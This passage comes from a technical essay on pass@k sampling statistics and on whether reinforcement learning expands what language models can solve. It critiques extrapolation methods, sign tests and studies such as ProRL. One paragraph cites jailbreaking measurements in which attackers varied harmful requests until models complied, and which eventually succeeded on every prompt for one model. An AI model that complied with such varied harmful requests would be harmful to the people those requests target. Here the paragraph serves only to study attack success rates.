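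The formula also assumes, before any fitting, that the model will eventually solve every problem. Coverage starts below 1 and rises, so a and b must both be negative. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches exp(0), which is 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes an alternative in which p is exactly zero on some share of the problems, so coverage levels off below 1 however large the budget. If coverage levels off only beyond the largest budget tested, both curves can fit the data equally well.

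Sometimes a model solves no problems, which leaves no curve to extend. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none of them solved any problem in 10,000 attempts each.

### A tail of hard problems

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where these curves come from. On any one problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^k falls exponentially, so every further 100 attempts multiply it by the same fraction. Averaged over a benchmark, it often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, so that it takes a doubling of k to multiply it by the same fraction. (Strictly, the power law applies to −log(pass@k), which is nearly equal to the failure rate when that rate is small.)

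The easy problems are solved within a few samples, so at large k the failure rate depends almost entirely on how many problems have p near 1/k or below. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the failure rate falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). For example, if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is constant, so b is 1 and the failure rate is 1/(k + 1). If b is 0.5, the evaluator needs four times as many samples to halve the failure rate.

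Tests of jailbreaking, where an attacker varies a harmful request until a model complies, support this account. The failure rate fell as a power law for most models, but faster for Llama 3 8B. Every prompt had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very hard prompts to slow the decline in its average failure rate.

This explains the curves convincingly, but it makes extrapolation look harder. The exponent b depends on the density of problems at values of p too small to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that with n samples per problem, they can't resolve success probabilities between 0 and 1/n. They count how many problems fall in that range and fit a distribution with the same share there, so its shape near zero comes from the family of curves they chose. On synthetic data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth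 of the relative error of ordinary curve fitting. That result is a fair test of the method when a power law holds, but it can't show that a real benchmark follows one.

Singh and Singh prove that n samples per problem can't determine b either. They construct two smooth distributions that give the same table, one with b = 1 and one with b = 2. Even if the evaluator knew that b was 1, the forecast could be far off. For n = 64, they construct two distributions with the same table and the same exponent whose failure rates eventually differ by a factor of five.

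### The Beta-Binomial forecast

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue that fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k is poor statistics, because the estimates at different k come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and they have unequal variances. In their tests, this method often predicted pass rates above 100%. The early part of the curve can also be misleading. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. At k = 1, the first term accounts for almost all of it, and extending that term alone to k = 1,000 would give a predicted failure rate of 0.09%. The true rate would be about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the second term.

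Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters. Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used this family of distributions to derive a power law. For each choice of parameters, the Beta-Binomial formula gives the probability of c successes in n attempts. Kazdan and colleagues choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. They count a problem with no successes as n failures, so they don't have to treat its p as zero.

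They also sample adaptively, drawing each new answer for the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. This puts more of the sampling budget into the hard problems, which determine pass@k at large k.

They tested the method on MATH, CodeContests and a set of jailbreaking prompts, forecasting pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from far fewer samples per problem. Its forecasts were closer than the earlier methods' forecasts to the results from 10,000 samples per problem, which is evidence that it is useful over that range. But with 10,000 samples they couldn't measure p much below 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI developers need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher than this experiment could test.

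The method assumes that p is above zero on every problem, so the fitted model, like Brown and colleagues' curve, implies that enough samples would solve everything. If p were zero on some problems, the adaptive rule would eventually direct every new sample to them, because their success counts would never rise. The method also assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across the benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues point out that even with unlimited samples, the forecast may settle on a value that differs from the true pass@k.

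On GSM8K, Singh and Singh fitted a Beta-Binomial model to the table for 64 samples per problem, without adaptive sampling. It predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000, but the reference estimate was 0.21%. The 70-billion-parameter model solves all but one of the 127 GSM8K problems more than 20% of the time, and it solves the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. A smooth curve fitted mostly to the easy problems assigns almost no probability to a problem that hard. On the other benchmarks, the predicted failure rates were too high, by 33% and 43% on MATH and by 6% on CodeContests.

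### Unseen species

Ecologists have long faced a similar problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount, Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with the formula

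new species ≈ f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

where fᵢ is the number of species seen exactly i times and t is the amount of new sampling divided by the amount already done. For another two years, t is 1 and the answer is 75.

On a benchmark, each problem is a species, and each correct answer is a sighting of it. One of the sampling schemes that Orlitsky and colleagues analyse fits benchmarks well because it gives every item its own probability of appearing in each round. If 20 problems each have exactly one success in 64 answers, one more answer to every problem should solve about 20/64, or 0.3, previously unsolved problems. The formula works best for problems with a small p. At t = 1, a problem that the model solved in all n answers adds one to the estimate if n is odd and subtracts one if n is even, so the evaluator should leave such problems out.

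The formula is reliable up to t = 1, or twice the original number of samples. Singh and Singh's theorem still applies there, but the range of possible failure rates can be fairly small. For example, the two populations described earlier, which have identical tables at three samples, have failure rates of 14.3% and 12.0% at six attempts.

When t is greater than 1, the powers of t dominate the estimate. At t = 10, one problem with six successes changes it by a million. Efron and Thisted reduced this effect by shrinking the later terms, and Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed versions work for t up to a multiple of the logarithm of the sample size. They also proved that no estimator works for substantially larger t on every distribution. Because the limit is logarithmic, going from 100 observations to 10,000 only doubles it.

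Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed estimator to what language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sites, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many queries (t = 100). GPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems and had an estimated total of 1,189. GPT-3.5 produced 868 but had a lower estimated total of 1,064. The natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of observations per model, is about 13, so t = 100 is far outside the range where the mathematical guarantee is useful. The totals could still be about right, but only if the theorems a model almost never names follow the same pattern as those it names occasionally.

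Chao's estimators put the number of unseen species at roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen once and twice. If 20 problems were solved once and ten were solved twice, this suggests 20 more solvable problems. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026), which counts the brands and websites in repeated chatbot answers, notes that Chao2, the version for this kind of data, gives a lower bound. A problem with a one-in-a-billion chance of being solved per sample will almost never be among those solved once or twice, so it has almost no effect on the estimate. The correction therefore raises the lower bound on the number of solvable problems but does not measure the boundary.

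These methods would also miss the outlier in GSM8K. In 64 samples, the model would fail to solve that problem about 92% of the time, and it would solve almost every other problem several times. With no problems solved just once or twice, an estimator that relies on such problems would predict that more samples would solve no new ones, even though 1,000 attempts would solve the outlier about 73% of the time.

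For forecasts far beyond the original sample, Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that the distribution has a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues assume much the same about hard problems. An evaluator can estimate pass@k directly up to n and, with some care, to about 2n. Smoothing may extend that by a few multiples of n. A forecast for 100n depends on the assumed tail, and the best support for it is a record of accurate forecasts on similar problems, similarly far beyond the sample.

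### Forecasts for a single problem

Even with an accurate forecast of the average, an evaluator can't identify which of the unsolved problems the model could solve. Suppose the failure rate on a benchmark after k samples falls as k^(−0.2). Going from 64 samples to 1,000 would then solve about 42% of the problems left unsolved after 64. These problems all have the same record of 64 failures, so a forecast based only on counts must assign each the same 42% chance. But one might have a per-sample success probability of p = 0.01 and be almost certain to be solved, while another might have p = 10^−9.

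An evaluator who expects 1,000 samples to solve 42% of the unsolved problems shouldn't say that the group as a whole is beyond the model's reach. But a claim that training made a particular problem solvable depends on the base model's p for that problem, and good forecasts for the rest of the benchmark can't replace sampling more answers to it.

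## Why two lower bounds do not measure a gain

To find out what training added, researchers often sample the base model and the trained model on the same benchmark and count the problems that only the trained model solved as new ability. But the number of problems each model solved is only a lower bound on the number it can solve, and subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. If a base model can solve at least 77 problems and a trained model at least 81, the true difference could be four, twenty, or negative.

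### What a claim of gain requires

Suppose "can solve" means that p is at least 1%. To show that training brought a problem inside the boundary, a researcher needs evidence that the trained model's p is above 1% and the base model's p was below it. At 95% confidence, three correct answers out of 64 are enough for the trained model, and 299 straight failures are enough for the base model. If the base model has only 64 straight failures, its p could still be as high as 4.6%, so the claim is unproven however well the trained model did. Showing that training removed an ability requires the same evidence with the two models swapped.

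A success shows that p is above zero, but subtracting one model's solved set from the other's also treats every run of failures as if p were zero. Suppose the base model has p = 0.001 and the trained model has p = 0.01 on each of 100 problems, and each model gives 256 answers per problem. The base model has a 22.6% chance of solving a given problem at least once, and the trained model has a 92.4% chance. The chance that the trained model solves a problem and the base model misses it is 0.924 × 0.774, or about 0.71. On average, about 71 problems will look newly solved and about 2 will look lost.

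The base model could solve any of the 100 problems given enough attempts. With ten times as many answers, it would solve about 92 of them, as the trained model did with 256. The trained model is better on every problem, so training lost none of them. If the threshold for "can solve" is 0.001 or lower, no problems crossed the boundary, and if it is between 0.001 and 0.01, all 100 did. No threshold gives the figure of 71, and a different sampling budget would have produced a different number.

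### Two runs of the same model

Even two runs of the same model will solve different sets of problems. Let q be the chance that a run of k answers solves a given problem at least once. The chance that exactly one of two runs solves it is 2q(1 − q), which peaks at one half when q is one half. If p is the chance that a single answer is correct, then q = 1 − (1 − p)^k, which equals one half when p = 1 − 2^(−1/k), or about 0.69/k. The two runs are therefore most likely to differ on problems where p is about 1.1% with 64 answers per problem, or about 0.27% with 256. With more answers per problem, both runs will probably solve the problems that were borderline, but harder problems become borderline instead.

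*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise. It comes from drawing different answers to the same question and is separate from the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

Researchers can use an ordinary pass@k curve to estimate how many problems a second run of the same model will appear to gain or lose. The chance that the first run solves a problem and the second misses it is q(1 − q), which equals (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k). Averaged over problems, that is pass@2k minus pass@k. So the second run appears to gain, on average, the same share of problems that doubling the budget would add, and to lose just as many. In the example with p = 0.001, a repeat run of the base model would appear to gain about 17 problems and lose about 17.

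### A study of agents that search

Zhai and colleagues test whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do with a search tool by subtracting one set of solved problems from another. They define the boundary by the limit of pass@k as k goes to infinity, but they treat a problem with no success in 64 attempts as outside it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, where each question requires facts from two articles. They also fine-tuned a second copy to imitate worked solutions to the same 200 questions. For each question, the tool searches ten paragraphs, two of which are relevant, and the model can search up to five times.

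The test has 100 problems in each of three categories. Comparison questions need two searches that the model can plan from the question alone. Bridge questions need a second search that depends on the result of the first. For example, the model may have to find a film's director before it can search for the director's nationality. The third category, mathematics without the search tool, is a control because the training included no mathematics.

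| Category | Solved by base model | Solved after reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (control) | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" on tasks like the bridge questions. They call the expansion substantial there and small on comparison questions, though the counts of problems gained and lost are identical. They base this distinction partly on the fine-tuned copy, which did about as well as the other trained model on comparison questions but solved only 73 bridge questions.

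The control is the best guide to how much of this could be chance. After training that had nothing to do with mathematics, six mathematics problems switched between solved and unsolved. The same number of bridge questions switched, but with a different split between gains and losses. The fine-tuned copy solved 89 of the mathematics problems, gaining five and losing none. That net gain is larger than the one on bridge questions, although nobody expected the training to affect mathematics.

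The pass@k curve gives a similar estimate. Going from 16 to 32 answers per question added about six bridge questions to the base model's total, and going from 32 to 64 added about four. If the additions keep shrinking at that rate, another doubling would add two or three. So a repeat run of the base model with 64 answers per question would probably appear to gain two or three bridge questions and lose two or three.

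### Five gained and one lost

An exact sign test asks how often chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the one observed. It uses only the discordant problems. If both models have the same p on every problem, each discordant problem is equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. Zhai and colleagues don't report such a test, but the arithmetic is short. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and in 14 of them at least five tosses go the same way. A split of 5 to 1 therefore has a p-value of 14/64, or 0.22. (A p-value is a different thing from the success probability p.)

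*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method solved three competition problems that neither its base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved, and missed none that they solved. A split of 3 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.25. Even when every discordant problem (one that only one of the two compared models solved) favors the same model, it takes at least six such problems to pass the usual 0.05 cutoff.

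Zhai and colleagues put more weight on a different comparison. On bridge questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the fine-tuned copy missed, and the copy solved one that the other model missed. This split has a p-value of 0.02, which is fairly good evidence that the two training methods led to different results. However, three models and three categories allow nine pairwise comparisons, and correcting for all nine raises the p-value to about 0.19. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so the difference may only mean that the copy got worse. The copy solved three questions that the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved, but that split is also compatible with chance (p = 0.34).

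The study's evidence is stronger if we combine the two search categories, which together have ten gains and two losses (p = 0.04). Nobody planned that test in advance, and the result wouldn't stay significant after much correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that training helped somewhat on search questions.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from a bootstrap, a method that simulates repeats of an experiment from its own results, that the 5-to-1 split is not an artifact of sampling noise. For each question, they redrew 64 outcomes using the observed success rate as the true one. A question with no successes in 64 answers has an observed rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every simulated repeat. Its usual standard error is zero for the same reason. The simulation can therefore turn solved questions into unsolved ones but never the reverse. As a result, its 95% interval for the number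 of bridge questions that the trained model solves is 74 to 80, which excludes the observed count of 81.

The bootstrap intervals also don't establish whether the model gained more bridge questions than it lost. They put the number gained between 2 and 8 and the number lost between 1 and 5, and these ranges overlap. Zhai and colleagues point out that the gains stay above zero, but so would the gains between two runs of the base model.

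More problems or samples can make the imbalance undeniable, but it would still be evidence about a finite sampling budget. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on training models to write formal specifications for programs, compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on 300 problems, with up to 256 answers per problem. The trained model alone solved 33 and the starting model alone solved one. Chance would almost never produce that split, so training raised the probability of solving these problems within 256 answers. Yet the gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 answers, as the starting model kept solving more problems. In the example with p = 0.001 and p = 0.01, the split of 71 to 2 would also pass a sign test.

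### The widening gap

Zhai and colleagues' best argument is about the shape of the curves. If training only made the model more reliable, they reason, its advantage should be largest with one attempt and disappear as k grows, as Yue and colleagues reported for mathematics. They found the opposite on bridge questions, where the base model led by 2.8 points with one attempt, but the trained model led by 1.5 points at 16 attempts and 4.0 at 64.

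This is a reasonable thing to look for, but sharpening can also produce a widening gap. The example shows it, since every problem in it is one the base model can solve:

| Answers per problem | Base model, p = 0.001 | Trained model, p = 0.01 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 13.3 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47.4% | 41.2 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 92.4% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100.0% | 36.8 |
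| 5,000 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 |

The gap widens until k is about 255 and then closes, so a researcher who stopped at 256 answers would see it at its widest and might well conclude that it was permanent. In general, the gap on a problem is largest when k is between 1/p for the trained model and 1/p for the base model, so on hard problems it can widen across the whole range of an ordinary experiment. The base model's lead at small k doesn't change this, because training could have lowered p slightly on easy problems and raised it on hard ones. The curves would then cross without any problem entering or leaving the solvable set.

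The widening is also less regular than the headline result suggests. Zhai and colleagues drew separate samples for each limit on the number of searches. On bridge questions, the trained model's lead over the base model, in points, was:

| Searches allowed | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +4.0 |
| 2 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
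| 3 | −2.9 | +2.9 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 5 | −2.8 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +4.0 |

Both models level off at two searches by their own measure, so the last three rows nearly repeat one experiment. With three searches allowed, the trained model's lead shrinks from 3.5 points at 16 attempts to 2.0 points at 64. But the trained model is ahead at 64 attempts in every row, which makes a small real improvement more likely than the sign test alone would suggest, at least for these 100 questions.

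An earlier checkpoint from the same training run suggests that the gain may be small. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model. The other three questions of the four-question net gain came in the last 150 steps, when training rewards showed no upward trend. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as late training pushing the boundary outward, but sampling noise would also produce a difference of about three questions between two checkpoints.

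Their explanation of the gain is hard to reconcile with their definition of the boundary. They conclude that training shifts probability towards the more successful of the base model's existing strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". They add that this can enlarge what the model solves only if the base model already contains such strategies in small numbers. But under their definition, any question for which the base model has a successful strategy, however rare, is already inside its boundary, so this mechanism is sharpening. Their results might show a modest expansion if the definition included a threshold, but they don't choose one.

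### Gaps that shrink

A gap between two models at one attempt is an even worse guide to the boundary. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models, including GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) and Tmax-9B (nine billion), on terminal tasks, in which a model uses the command line to configure systems or repair code. On the 100 tasks in the TBLite benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with one attempt and Tmax-9B solved 55.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. With 32 attempts, they solved 92.0% and 84.0%, a gap of 8.0 points.

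More than half of the original gap therefore came from tasks that the smaller model could solve, but not reliably. The remaining 8 points might shrink further. After 32 failures on a task, the 95% upper bound on p is 8.9%, so Tmax-9B might solve some of the tasks it missed one time in twelve.

The study also includes Qwen3.5-9B, the base model from which Tmax-9B was trained. With one attempt, Tmax-9B led its base by 55.1% to 42.0%, but with 32 attempts the base led by 85.0% to 84.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, Tmax-9B led by 9.9 points with one attempt and still led by 5.6 points with 32. The remaining lead could be expansion at some threshold, or the base model may just need more attempts on harder tasks.

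On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. On another, Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Subtracting Qwen3.5-9B's solved tasks from GLM-5.2's counts only the second task as beyond Qwen3.5-9B. But a model with p = 1/32 fails 32 times in a row about 36% of the time, so Qwen3.5-9B's p could easily be the same on both tasks. The comparison does show that GLM-5.2 is far more reliable on both, which is a stronger result than a set difference. If "can solve" means succeeding at least half the time, both tasks are inside GLM-5.2's boundary and outside Qwen3.5-9B's.

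Milletarì and Kundu found the same pattern in their business tasks. With one attempt per task, the Qwen model they tested was clearly better after reinforcement learning, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had nearly vanished at 20. Most of the single-attempt gain was therefore in reliability, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions can solve the same tasks.

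### Equal budgets and a control run

Researchers can make these comparisons much more informative with fairly simple changes, starting with giving both models the same budget. Suppose two identical models each have a probability p = 0.005 of solving any of 100 problems in a single answer, and one gets 64 answers per problem while the other gets 256. The one with more answers will appear to gain about 52 problems and lose about 8. The budget includes the length allowed for each answer, since a model that runs out of tokens fails even on problems it could otherwise solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. At tight token limits, 82% of the change in single-answer accuracy came from whether the model finished within the limit.

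The next control is to run the base model twice with the same settings and budget. The apparent gains and losses between the two runs show how many discordant problems to expect when nothing has changed. This control would have required Zhai and colleagues to run another 6,400 attempts on the bridge questions.

Yang subtracts the reverse count, a control that takes less compute than rerunning the base model. Across 18 pairs of models and 300 physics problems, with eight answers per problem, there were 392 cases where only the trained model solved the problem and 457 where only the starting model did. Reported alone, the 392 would look like a lot of new ability. The subtraction works well if the losses are all noise. But if training removed some abilities, it would cancel real gains against real losses, which a repeat run of the base model would avoid.

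### Fresh samples on discordant problems

The most useful remedy is to draw new, larger samples on the problems that only one model solved. The samples have to be new because the old ones determined which problems to retest. A problem counts as gained only if the base model happened to fail every time and the trained model happened to succeed, so the old samples probably understate the base model's p and overstate the trained model's.

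*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of the overstatement. It singles out eight problems that a base model and a model trained with reinforcement learning both failed 16 times, but that a third system solved at least once. The third system's success rate on these problems fell from 9.4% in the original samples to 3.6% with 256 samples per problem. The paper therefore does not count them as evidence that the third system can solve problems the trained model cannot.

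Yang also retested the starting models on 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. With 56 more answers per problem, the starting models solved 87. Another 22 were no longer one-sided when Yang regenerated the answers, and in nine the answers differed only in form. That left three problems that only a trained model had solved, or five out of 144 with a further set of 23 included. Many reversals are to be expected when the first comparison used only eight answers per problem, but they show that a count of one-sided wins from so few answers can be poor evidence of a gain.

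More of the gain remains with larger sampling budgets. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) applied most of these remedies to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. With up to 128 images per prompt from each model, the trained version alone satisfied 20 of 398 prompts and the base model alone satisfied 3. People checked these results by hand, and an exact test gave a p-value below 0.001. After the checkers agreed on written rules for disputed images, the split was 20 to 5 (p = 0.004). Bhatnagar then drew 896 more images from the base model for each of the 20 prompts, and the base model satisfied ten of those prompts.

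The base model could therefore already handle ten of the 20 prompts that made up the apparent gain, succeeding on about one image in several hundred. For each of the other ten, the 896 new failures put the base model's success rate below about 0.7%, even after correcting for all 20 retests. That assumes the automatic judges missed no correct image, since people checked only the images that the judges had passed. Eight of these ten prompts ask for both an unusual colour and a position, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. If the trained model succeeds on the ten more than 1% of the time, they are much better candidates for expansion at a 1% threshold than the original 20 were.

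Retesting will still leave some false gains. In the example with p = 0.001, another 1,024 answers per problem would solve about 46 of the 71 problems that looked like gains. The other 25 would still look like real gains, though p is the same on all 71.

Still, the check is small compared with the original experiment because it covers only a few problems. Zhai and colleagues could draw 1,024 new attempts from the base model on each of the five gained bridge questions. That is 5,120 attempts in all, fewer than the 6,400 used to test the base model on that category. If the base model's p on these questions is anywhere near the 4.6% that 64 failures allow, it would almost certainly solve them. If it failed every time on all five, its p would be below about 0.45% on each, and this upper bound would support the claim of expansion.

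## The dispute over whether reinforcement learning takes a model past its base

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can enable a model to solve problems its base model couldn't, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. Both sides rely on repeated sampling, so any claim that training added or removed an ability depends on how they interpret failures. Larger samples have overturned some of those interpretations.

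### Crossing curves

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. They tested mathematics on six benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested models that write code and a model that answers mathematics questions about images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt without worked examples, even though base models often answer in the wrong format without them.

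The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the results for code and images were similar. At k = 128 on Minerva, a benchmark of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems.

A higher total doesn't show that the base model solved the same problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared the solved sets. On AIME 2024 and in coding, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model did. This overlap is the best evidence for their side. If the successes are genuine (they checked some of the reasoning by hand), training added almost nothing on those benchmarks, and further sampling could only add to the base model's set. The few problems that only the trained model solved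 are possible cases of expansion.

Yue and colleagues' claim that training narrows what a model can solve is harder to support, because it depends on the trained model's failures. After 128 failures on a problem, p could be as high as 2.3%, so the trained model might solve many of the Minerva problems it missed if it had a few hundred more attempts. Yue and colleagues also find that more problems have zero accuracy after training and describe them as unsolvable, but a finite number of failures can't show that.

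Training probably did lower p on some problems, though. In one run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Sampling noise is unlikely to produce a steady decline or the same crossing on so many benchmarks. Less varied answers don't fully explain the fall either, because when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

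They also treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what RLVR can achieve, and measure how far models trained with each of six algorithms fall short of it when given one attempt per problem. The shortfall ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points on held-out problems. But pass@256 is a lower bound on what the base model can solve, so sampling the base model more would make the shortfall bigger.

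The study also claims that distillation (training on solutions written by a stronger model) "genuinely" expands what a model can do. The evidence is that a distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's. More samples could close such a gap, so this claim is weaker than the finding about RLVR. It may well be true, since a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never produce, but the curves alone establish it only for the sampling budgets tested.

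Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. They leave open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggest that models might learn more by interacting with an environment over many steps, as in the search experiments by Zhai and colleagues.

### A retest with up to 16,384 attempts

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA and elsewhere tested longer training in a project called ProRL. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and used GRPO with several additions meant to keep it exploring, including periodic resets of the reference model that limits how far training can drift. They argued that the base model matches the trained model only in areas where the base was already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially expand reasoning in other areas.

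Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this with much larger sampling budgets. They used Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and focused on tasks that the ProRL team had identified as hard for the base model. They also clarified the instructions and allowed more answer formats, because the base model often wrote answers in a form the verifier didn't accept.

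| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Digit sequences (arc_1d) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
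| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power function | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

The dice task shows how much the number of attempts matters. With four attempts per question, ProRL solved 82% and the base model solved none. The base model reached 54% by 2,048 attempts, 86% by 4,096 and 100% by 8,192. A study that stopped at 2,048 would have wrongly counted nearly half of the questions as new ability. On nine tasks, including dice and the hard graph-colouring set, the base model eventually solved every question.

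Wu and colleagues list graph colouring with 20 vertices among the tasks where support expanded, but the case for expansion is already weak. The base model solved 40.6% of the questions with 1,024 attempts, 76.2% with 2,048 and 90.1% with 4,096, so doubling the attempts once or twice more might close the gap.

In some of these curves, however, the rate at which the model solves its remaining questions rises. If each question has a fixed p and the samples are independent, that rate can only fall. The dice scores move in steps of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions. Between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, the base model solved three of its 26 unsolved questions. At that rate, it should have solved about five of the remaining 23 in the next 2,048 attempts, but it solved 16. On the 20-vertex task, the rate between 512 and 1,024 attempts implies a score of at most about 48% at 2,048, well below the 76.2%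 recorded.

Chance could explain one such jump, but several at similar numbers of attempts make it more likely that something else also changed, such as the prompt or how the software extracted answers. The base model's successes still count if the answers are correct. But researchers shouldn't extrapolate from these curves, or assume that the base model would have needed thousands of attempts under the later conditions.

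### The gap on Boxnet

ProRL's best evidence of expansion comes from Boxnet, where each answer is a structured list. The gap stayed nearly constant as the number of attempts grew, measuring 14.8 points at 2,048 attempts and 14.7 at 16,384.

A persistent gap is still compatible with sharpening. When p is small, multiplying it by 32 has almost the same effect on pass@k as multiplying k by 32, because both depend on the product of p and k. If ProRL had simply made correct answers 32 times more likely, its score with a given number of attempts would match the base model's score with 32 times as many. The match is remarkably close:

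| Base model's attempts | Base model's score | ProRL's attempts | ProRL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.8% | 2 | 15.1% |
| 256 | 20.9% | 8 | 21.0% |
| 1,024 | 25.3% | 32 | 25.8% |
| 4,096 | 30.8% | 128 | 29.4% |
| 16,384 | 34.5% | 512 | 34.3% |

The fit is worst at a single ProRL attempt, where the scores differ by 3.4 points. The scores are averages over questions, so they don't prove that p rose by the same factor on each one, but they show that a uniform gain in efficiency would produce nearly the whole result. If the gain was uniform, the base model should match ProRL's 49.2% after about 524,000 attempts per question. If the base model can't solve some questions with any number of attempts, its curve should level off below 49.2%. The existing data can't distinguish these two possibilities.

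A supporter of ProRL could reply, as in the twenty-step example, that such a large increase counts as expansion in practice. On the 20-vertex task, ProRL solved 88.1% of questions on its first attempt, while the base model needed thousands of attempts to reach a similar score. But this result doesn't support the stronger claim that no amount of sampling from the base model would have found the answers.

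### Tasks where training did harm

The retest also provides better evidence of loss than a count of missed problems. On the power function task, ProRL reached 90.1% with eight attempts and stayed there through 1,024. For each question it never solved, those 1,024 failures put p below about 0.29%. The base model solved every question within 32 attempts. If its p had also been below 0.29% on the questions ProRL missed, it would have had less than a 9% chance of solving each one within 32 attempts and would have been very unlikely to solve them all.

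ProRL's p must therefore have been lower than the base model's on at least some of these questions, under the same settings and scoring. This is a real loss at some threshold above 0.29%, which is more than most comparisons show.

The result on leg counting is similar but less clear. ProRL's score stayed at 30% from the second attempt to the 1,024th, while the base model's rose from 4% to 40%. The base model needed hundreds of attempts for its last few successes, so its chance of solving those questions on a single attempt may have been only slightly higher than ProRL's.

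ProRL's answers had become less varied, which would explain such flat curves, because when a model settles on a wrong answer, extra attempts mostly repeat it. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question on five mathematics benchmarks and measured their entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more alternatives. The average fell from 1.30 to 0.66, or from the equivalent of about 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so much of this concentration was useful.

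The wording of ProRL's answers became more varied over the same training, with average entropy per token rising from 0.44 to 0.52. A researcher who looked only at token entropy would have concluded that the model was exploring more.

### What 163 lost questions show

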